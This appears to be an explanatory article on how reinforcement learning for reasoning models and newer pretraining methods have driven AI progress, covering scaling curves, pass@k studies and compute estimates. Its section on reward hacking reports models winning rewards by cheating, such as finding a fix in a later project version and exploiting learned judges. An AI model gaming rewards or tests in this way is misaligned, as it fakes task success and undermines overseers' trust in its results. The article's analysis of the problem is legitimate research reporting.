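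Difficulty matters as much as price. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task it never completes may be impossible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory might drop the task for a harder one, so somebody has to keep making harder tasks as the model improves.

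### Reward hacking

A model can earn a reward without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer. In a software environment, it may find the fix in a later version of the project that the environment's builders forgot to remove. A cheat gets the same advantage as a real solution would, so the method reinforces rare cheats as strongly as rare solutions. If the model finds such a trick in one attempt out of 16 and the honest attempts all fail, that attempt gets an advantage of +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size.

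The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations." The interviewees also thought that models had become better behaved over the previous year, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that reward hacking is still a problem.

This problem also explains why DeepSeek used simple rules to grade R1-Zero. A neural network trained to judge answers can grade a much wider range of work, but DeepSeek found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. DeepSeek used them to make R1 more helpful and harmless, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore works best where a correct answer is hard to fake. Even code that passes a project's tests may be badly designed, and few kinds of office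 work come with tests.

### How far does more training go?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and measured its pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held back from the training set. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

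pass rate = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, the model has made 20% of that gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

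Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed the forecast closely. They also used the curve to separate design choices that raise the ceiling from those that only help training reach it sooner.

| Design choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise (32-bit) arithmetic in the last layer | Raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 | – |
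| Newer update rules (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Raised it by a large margin | – |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Raised it | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Raised it | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Raised it | Beat the small model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute |
| Generating attempts continuously while training | Little change | Much faster |
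| How to scale the advantages | Little change | Little change |

The arithmetic fix gave one of the biggest gains. Laboratories usually run one program to generate attempts and another to train on them, and small rounding differences make the two compute different probabilities for the same token. The update rule depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so the errors directly affect training. By contrast, dividing by the standard deviation, the most distinctive part of the advantage formula, hardly matters, because subtracting the mean alone worked about as well.

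These effects aren't simply additive, because whether a choice raises the ceiling depends on what else is in the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the altered versions reached roughly the same ceiling as the full recipe and differed mainly in speed. The arithmetic fix, which added nine percentage points in the first set of experiments, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model here, though it still helped a larger one.

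Other developers report a straight line when they plot performance against the logarithm of the amount of training. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model's success rate on its training tasks grows this way with no plateau. This is compatible with an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to two training runs and found that they fit almost equally well. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one also trained on code began to level off. Forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

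Some longer runs have stalled. ProRL, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with large gains. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the improvement faded and performance sometimes got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, has the model make more attempts at each problem.

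Such a ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Developers can raise it with a larger model, longer attempts or fresh tasks, which helps explain why they spend so much on environments. Recent industry reports describe models whose scores have not yet levelled off. The coding scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) were still rising with more training on synthetic tasks, and DeepSeek got further gains by merging the models from separate runs and training again from the merged model. If the S-curve holds in general, though, extra compute on a fixed set of tasks gives a limited improvement, and a lasting increase in the rate of progress needs a continuing supply of something else, such as fresh tasks or larger models.

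### New abilities or better odds?

R1-Zero learned to solve problems that its base model, the model before reinforcement learning, usually got wrong. It may have learned something new, or learned to do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Training has raised its pass@1, the average score on a single attempt, from 2% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only one.

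Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave much the same result.

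A model can guess a numerical answer if it tries often enough, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that training had made existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every *k*.

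The training step suggests two reasons. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves produces no advantage, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new ideas. Reinforcing one approach also makes the model less likely to try others, including a few that would have worked on other problems.

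But the argument doesn't rule out learning in stages. A model can practise on easier problems until it sometimes solves harder ones, which then produce a signal. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models build new lines of reasoning this way, by getting better at the separate steps. The clearest demonstration is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which uses families of artificial problems designed to require strategies the model doesn't have. With staged training, the model learned to solve one such family completely. ProRL also widened the range of problems a model could solve, mainly on puzzles where the base model did badly. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, and named longer training and tasks with many steps as promising directions.

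### The dispute in 2026

Cheng and colleagues found that both views can be right. They trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and compared them with their base models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The most common pattern was the one Yue and colleagues had described, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, one model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Small changes to the training data could also reverse the direction of the effect, as adding 5,000 coding problems did on one programming benchmark.

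They also classified the strategies in the solutions. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from all 16 of the base model's attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a faster search. This is limited evidence of a new ability, because a strategy missing from 16 attempts might appear in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing how often existing strategies are used can either widen or narrow the range of solvable problems.

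Short training runs seem mostly to make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that one small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when it was given 64 attempts at each. In another experiment, accuracy seemed to have levelled off at 30%, but 2,000 more training steps raised it to 41%. The paper concludes that short training draws out abilities the model already has, and that sustained training can add modest real improvements.

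Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a solution where the trained model does better. Training had raised a small model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the best next token. These substitutions occurred at only 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, was enough to recover 35%.

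So the base model could carry out most of the reasoning once something steered it. But 4% of a typical solution is still about 250 tokens, and each of them affects everything the model writes afterwards. The base model would not have made those choices if it had simply favored its most probable outputs more strongly. Zhang and colleagues tried a sampling method that does this, and it helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. "Sharpening" is therefore too simple a description of the training's effect on hard problems, even if most of the skill comes from pretraining.

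The narrowing also looks partly avoidable. Zhang and colleagues' mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, but it had to run both models at every step. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose together with its pass@1 during training, which is encouraging. However, Meta measured this on the training tasks, and a base model usually needs more than 16 attempts to catch up with the trained one. Nearly all the detailed experiments use models far smaller than the ones that set records.

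On long tasks, making a model more reliable at each step can matter as much as giving it new abilities. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right. At 90% reliability per step, it would finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it would finish 37% of the time. The model arguably already had the ability at 90%, but it failed too often to be useful. Real tasks are more forgiving, since a model can often notice a mistake and correct it.

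## How large was the gain from reasoning models?

The first reasoning models scored far higher in mathematics and science than earlier models, although their extra training took little compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model without that training would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to reach the same scores. But reasoning models also use much more compute on each answer, so some of the gain should be attributed to that compute rather than to the training.

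### From test scores to compute

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then used the curve to find the compute that matched a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart.

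For example, they treated o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. To match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, an ordinary GPT model would have needed about nine times as much compute, or about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute.

Ho and Berg also used two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. They compared GPT-4o with o1-preview and o3, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without "extended thinking". The gains ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. The gains varied a lot between tests. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more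 on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

The pairs are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. In either case, the estimate would include gains from other improvements. The curve, however, lowers the estimate because it attributes all of the GPT models' improvement to compute, when some came from new methods. This overstates the effect of compute, so a reasoning model's score converts into too little compute.

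The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's database infers the compute of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. With the curve held fixed, an error of that size in GPT-4o's figure could change a ninefold gain to as little as 4× or as much as 20×. Using test scores to estimate compute, and then using that compute to interpret test scores, is also somewhat circular.

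OpenAI's internal measurements avoid some of these problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If these are points on the ECI, the gap equals more than three and a half years of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. Longer answers can explain much more of this gap than better pretraining can, because o3 uses far more compute on each question than GPT-4o does.

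### Was it a bigger advance than the Transformer?

Ho and Berg think the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on the tests they used. The comparison depends heavily on scale, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Those experiments used tiny models, and the advantage could be far larger at GPT-4o's size. They also measured how well a model predicts text in general, while the reasoning estimate comes from three tests in mathematics and science.

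Reasoning helps less on other tasks, though it usually makes some difference. Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark on which Epoch AI had tested both models in a pair. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models barely beat ordinary ones at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o.

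The ease of checking answers doesn't explain every case. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and had probably used more training compute. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the share of ordinary work that benefits little from reasoning is probably larger than the 10% figure suggests.

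### Better training or longer answers?

Ho and Berg divided the gain using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. They attributed the improvement with thinking off to training, and the further improvement with thinking on to inference compute. The two contributions were roughly equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2× from each.

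But switching off extended thinking doesn't hold inference compute constant. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. Some of what Ho and Berg counted as a training gain therefore came from longer answers.

A graph of accuracy against tokens can more clearly separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. When the token axis is logarithmic, a reasoning model's results usually lie near a straight line, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of percentage points. Longer answers move the results along this line. If training raises the line, the model does better with the same number of tokens.

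Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues on this basis that most of the initial gain came from longer answers. For the two Claude models, the split looks like this:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length, in points | Further gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

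The exact shares depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A straight line must fail somewhere, because accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. An S-curve would change the Mock AIME result in particular, but longer answers would still account for most of the gain.

A rough conversion supports the same conclusion. Ord cites estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about a 100-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, writing thirty times as many tokens, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did at the high end, is worth about ten times the training compute, which equals Ho and Berg's entire central estimate.

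Neither the training nor the extra tokens would have produced most of the gain alone, because the model could not make good use of such long answers before the training. The table shows how much of the improvement a developer has to pay for at every use. It can't show how much the training contributed, or how well the older model would have done with thirty times as many tokens.

### Ord's case that the gain is expensive

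When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one against reinforcement-learning compute and one against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

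A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much for inference. A later graph for o3 fits this fairly well, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

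By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same effect as using about three times as many tokens per answer. Ord finds that o1 does need about three times as many tokens to match o3, and that o3 needs about three times as many to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Developers have increased both reinforcement learning and tokens per answer. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports another order-of-magnitude increase in both training compute and inference-time reasoning, so the difference between the best scores of o1 and o3 reflects both increases.

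Reinforcement learning scales poorly, but increasing it was still worthwhile while it used little compute compared with pretraining. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the cost of running the model. This advantage disappears once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, because another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute then multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain as big as one of the early GPT generations would take a millionfold increase, which no company could afford.

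Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many tasks benefit more from extra inference than from extra reinforcement learning, but doubts the 10,000× figure. That figure comes from a few points on graphs without numbers, and better methods can change the slope. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute, though at much smaller scales than o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make its early reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the budget.

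So the graphs probably describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025 better than reinforcement learning in general. The millionfold figure is especially uncertain, since it combines that slope with a separate rough estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute.

### Do later models make the same gain cheaper?

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. That rate is about fivefold a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's overall estimate of a five- to tenfold annual decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for benchmark prices, which also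 reflect competition and cheaper hardware.

Some of this saving comes from shorter reasoning. For example, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a newer model needs only 5 million tokens to reach a level of performance that previously took 43 million, then better training or a stronger underlying model has replaced some of the longer reasoning. The same performance therefore does not require the split between training and inference that the first reasoning models used.

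Falling prices help less at the frontier. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that new, harder tasks often need more steps, and that users must pay for those steps each time. If a model can first do a complex job for $50,000, a tenfold annual decline would bring the price to $500 after two years, but by then developers will be working on new jobs that are just as expensive. Ord's point holds best for the newest capabilities, which also determine the records on the ECI.

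Newer models can also use far more reasoning on a problem than they did during training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives the example of a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. An early reasoning model like o1 or R1 would probably have stopped improving at about that length, but some recent models may keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman thinks laboratories began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

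This makes it harder to express the gain as a single number. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the three versions of GPT-5.6, each of which has five or six reasoning-effort settings. Each setting gives a different score for the same training compute, so an estimate like Ho and Berg's means little for such a model unless it specifies the token budget.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training

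GPT-5 is an example of the gain from reasoning models. OpenAI very likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

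GPT-4.5 came from a very large pretraining run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the run used between 0.9 and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An older Epoch AI table gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even for the larger model, estimates of compute differ by a factor of up to about seven.

Epoch AI uses a hypothetical example to show how a smaller training run could outperform a larger one. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and a developer who then spends more on post-training can overtake the larger model. Ho and Berg also found a roughly tenfold saving, so the example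 explains how their estimate would work but adds no new evidence for it.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data. Reinforcement learning also requires many attempts, which take longer with a bigger model. OpenAI was under commercial pressure too, since Anthropic's models had consistently beaten its own at coding. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

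OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute, which covers experiments as well as final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run was smaller. OpenAI may have used some of its savings on pretraining to work out how to do the post-training.

Reasoning may not explain all of GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.5 either. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was smaller and had no extended thinking. If he is right, a rival had already beaten GPT-4.5 at coding without extended thinking, and some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from the same kinds of improvement.

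The case also does not show that pretraining had stopped mattering. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess-playing language models to measure how pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. More pretraining kept improving the model's chance of finding a solution in many attempts. It also improved accuracy on a single attempt, but by less as the total budget grew. The compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training may therefore differ between small and large base models.

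### The 2025 forecast of a limit

A training method that starts with almost no compute can be scaled up very quickly for a while. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1, with ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* considered what would happen if companies kept increasing this compute tenfold every three to five months.

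Josh You took DeepSeek-R1 as a rough guide to o1. Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs of any kind had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times as much. At the pace he assumed, reinforcement learning would close that gap in roughly seven to eleven months, so he expected it to reach the limit set by total training compute by 2026. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, about 4× a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too.

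The estimate that reinforcement learning for R1 cost about 20% as much as pretraining is uncertain. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. But growth was so fast that starting from a base five times smaller would delay the limit by only two to four months.

Reinforcement learning did catch up with pretraining in compute use in some models. A chart that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the two used about equal compute. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes coding tools, scaled reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model 20 times beyond the previous version, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model.

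The tenfold increases in reinforcement-learning compute could not have lasted. Even a tenfold increase every five months, starting from R1 in January 2025, would have brought it to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, at least 60 times the total training compute of most Claude models released that year. Smaller developers fell far short of the forecast pace. Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning budget for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* was less than three times the estimated cost for R1 nearly two years earlier.

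You was right about compute, but the slowdown he thought possible had not appeared on the ECI by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had also predicted a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending. The forecast period runs through 2027, but METR's time horizons have become too uncertain to test the prediction well.

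### A single step or a lasting rate?

If reasoning training had been a one-time tenfold gain, it would have added about eleven months of progress at the pace in the earlier worked example. But by September 2026, the trend for reasoning models was about 20 ECI points above where the old non-reasoning trend would have been, which is more than three years of progress at the old pace. The first reasoning models could not have produced that gap alone, and other improvements contributed to it.

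Some of the extra progress came from quickly scaling up a kind of training that had started small, which can raise the rate of progress for a year or two but not permanently. *METR Time Horizons* works through a case where the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, then goes back to doubling every seven months. Models end up with horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, which puts them roughly two years ahead, but the lead then stops growing.

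The timing at individual companies also suggests that introducing reasoning and scaling it up had separate effects. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a forum user, points out that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025, months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, part of the recent progress at the frontier comes from Anthropic getting the gain OpenAI already had, and that gain would run out once Anthropic's reinforcement learning reached the same compute limit.

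OpenAI's progress, however, has stayed roughly linear at the faster pace since 2024, well past the point where cheap tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute should have ended. Something else must explain at least part of the continued progress. It could be more efficient reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, or a return to larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, so companies could still increase total training compute after reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining.

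## What changed in pretraining?

Reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model and runs it for every attempt at a task. Ways of building and pretraining models that use less compute can therefore also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

Most of the public evidence about these changes comes from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which release their models' weights with long technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they pretrain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei as writing that every frontier company regularly finds new compute multipliers, often about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and occasionally about 10×, but he named none of Anthropic's. The closed laboratories may use the methods below, better versions of them, or others that aren't publicly known.

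### Sparse mixture-of-experts layers

A Transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights of every feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs.

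The total parameters of such a model determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones that process any given token, determine most of the computation. DeepSeek-V3, on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 2.4 times as many total parameters but only a third more active ones. Moonshot's largest model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's site, Kimi (2026). About 104 billion of them are active, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the model's technical report.

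| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts chosen for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 6 of 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896 |

In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot measured how much training compute extra experts save. It trained small models that all used eight experts per token but had different total numbers of experts. To reach the same loss, models with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than models with 64, and 1.15 times less than models with 256, the number in DeepSeek-V3. Each further increase saves less. These test runs used thousands of times less compute than K2 itself.

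The gain over a dense model is larger but less certain. Byrnes guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that it is about 2×, or perhaps 3× for DeepSeek-V3's more refined version.

In return, the developer needs enough memory for all the experts, including the ones a token doesn't use, and has to move tokens between the chips that hold them. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others sit idle, so DeepSeek continually adjusts the router's scores to even out the load. Training can also become unstable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the weights. Doing this slows training by about 20%, so DeepSeek's software does so only after a jump.

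### The compute for one training run

A common estimate of pretraining compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, each active weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

6 × (32.6 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

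That is about five times the compute Epoch AI estimated for R1's reinforcement learning. At the same price per operation, K2's pretraining run would have cost about $5 million, excluding experiments, failed runs and staff. The formula also omits the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which becomes important in long texts.

Training a dense model with K2's total number of parameters would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 32 times as much as K2 took. This ratio overstates K2's efficiency gain, because the dense model would also have been better. Byrnes's guess is much smaller because the fair comparison is with a dense model that reaches the same loss.

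DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times K2's total, but about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models.

### Attention for long inputs

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also stores numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache, which grows with the text. This growth in computation and memory became a more pressing problem once models began to reason for tens of thousands of tokens or work as agents for hours.

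DeepSeek-V3.2 reduced the compute needed for attention by making it sparse. A small indexer, which itself uses little compute, scores the earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. V4 adds compression and alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind merges every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer selects 1,024 of these entries in the Pro model. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby text usually matters most.

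With a million tokens of text, the first kind of layer has 250,000 entries and attends fully to 1,024 of them, while the second has about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek estimates that, at this length, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 to produce a token and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

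Kimi K3 relies mostly on linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. For each token, the model computes a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, the information to store under it. In the simplest version, the matrix S changes by

S ← S + k vᵀ

and the model later retrieves information by multiplying S by a query. Since everything goes into the same matrix, new entries interfere with old ones. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, explains the refinements behind Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention. The model first checks what the matrix already returns for a key, then writes only the correction. It also lets old entries fade, at 128 different rates, so some rows can keep information throughout a document while others lose it within a few tokens.

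A matrix of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so K3 has one layer of full attention after every three linear ones. Only a quarter of its layers need a cache that grows with the text. Moonshot, K3's developer, reports in *Kimi Linear* that this kind of mixture outperformed full attention in its own comparison on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. If that result holds at K3's size, K3 saves memory without losing quality.

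### Connections between layers

In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which passes to the next layer. Both companies changed this. DeepSeek-V4 carries four running totals in parallel and mixes them between layers. Earlier versions of this idea often made training unstable, because repeated mixing could amplify the signal. DeepSeek therefore restricts the mixing to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such matrices can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are. The extra work makes a stage of its training pipeline take 6.7% longer.

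In Kimi K3, each layer can select which earlier groups of layers to take input from. Moonshot reports that this change raises training efficiency by about 25% with less than 2% overhead, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, with more rounding at each step down. Chips built for 8-bit arithmetic can do about twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16, and each number takes half the memory. DeepSeek now does much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, keeping more precision where rounding errors would do harm. V4 stores most of its key-value cache in 8 bits, which nearly halves the cache's size, and runs the indexer in 4 bits.

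A model has to learn to work with weights rounded to 4 bits. During V4's post-training, DeepSeek's software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the expert weights but rounds them to 4 bits before each use. Kimi K3 had similar training, starting in the first stage after pretraining. The main benefit at present is lower memory use. A set of 1.6 trillion weights takes up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 0.8 terabytes at 4. Current chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though DeepSeek thinks future chips could do this a third more efficiently.

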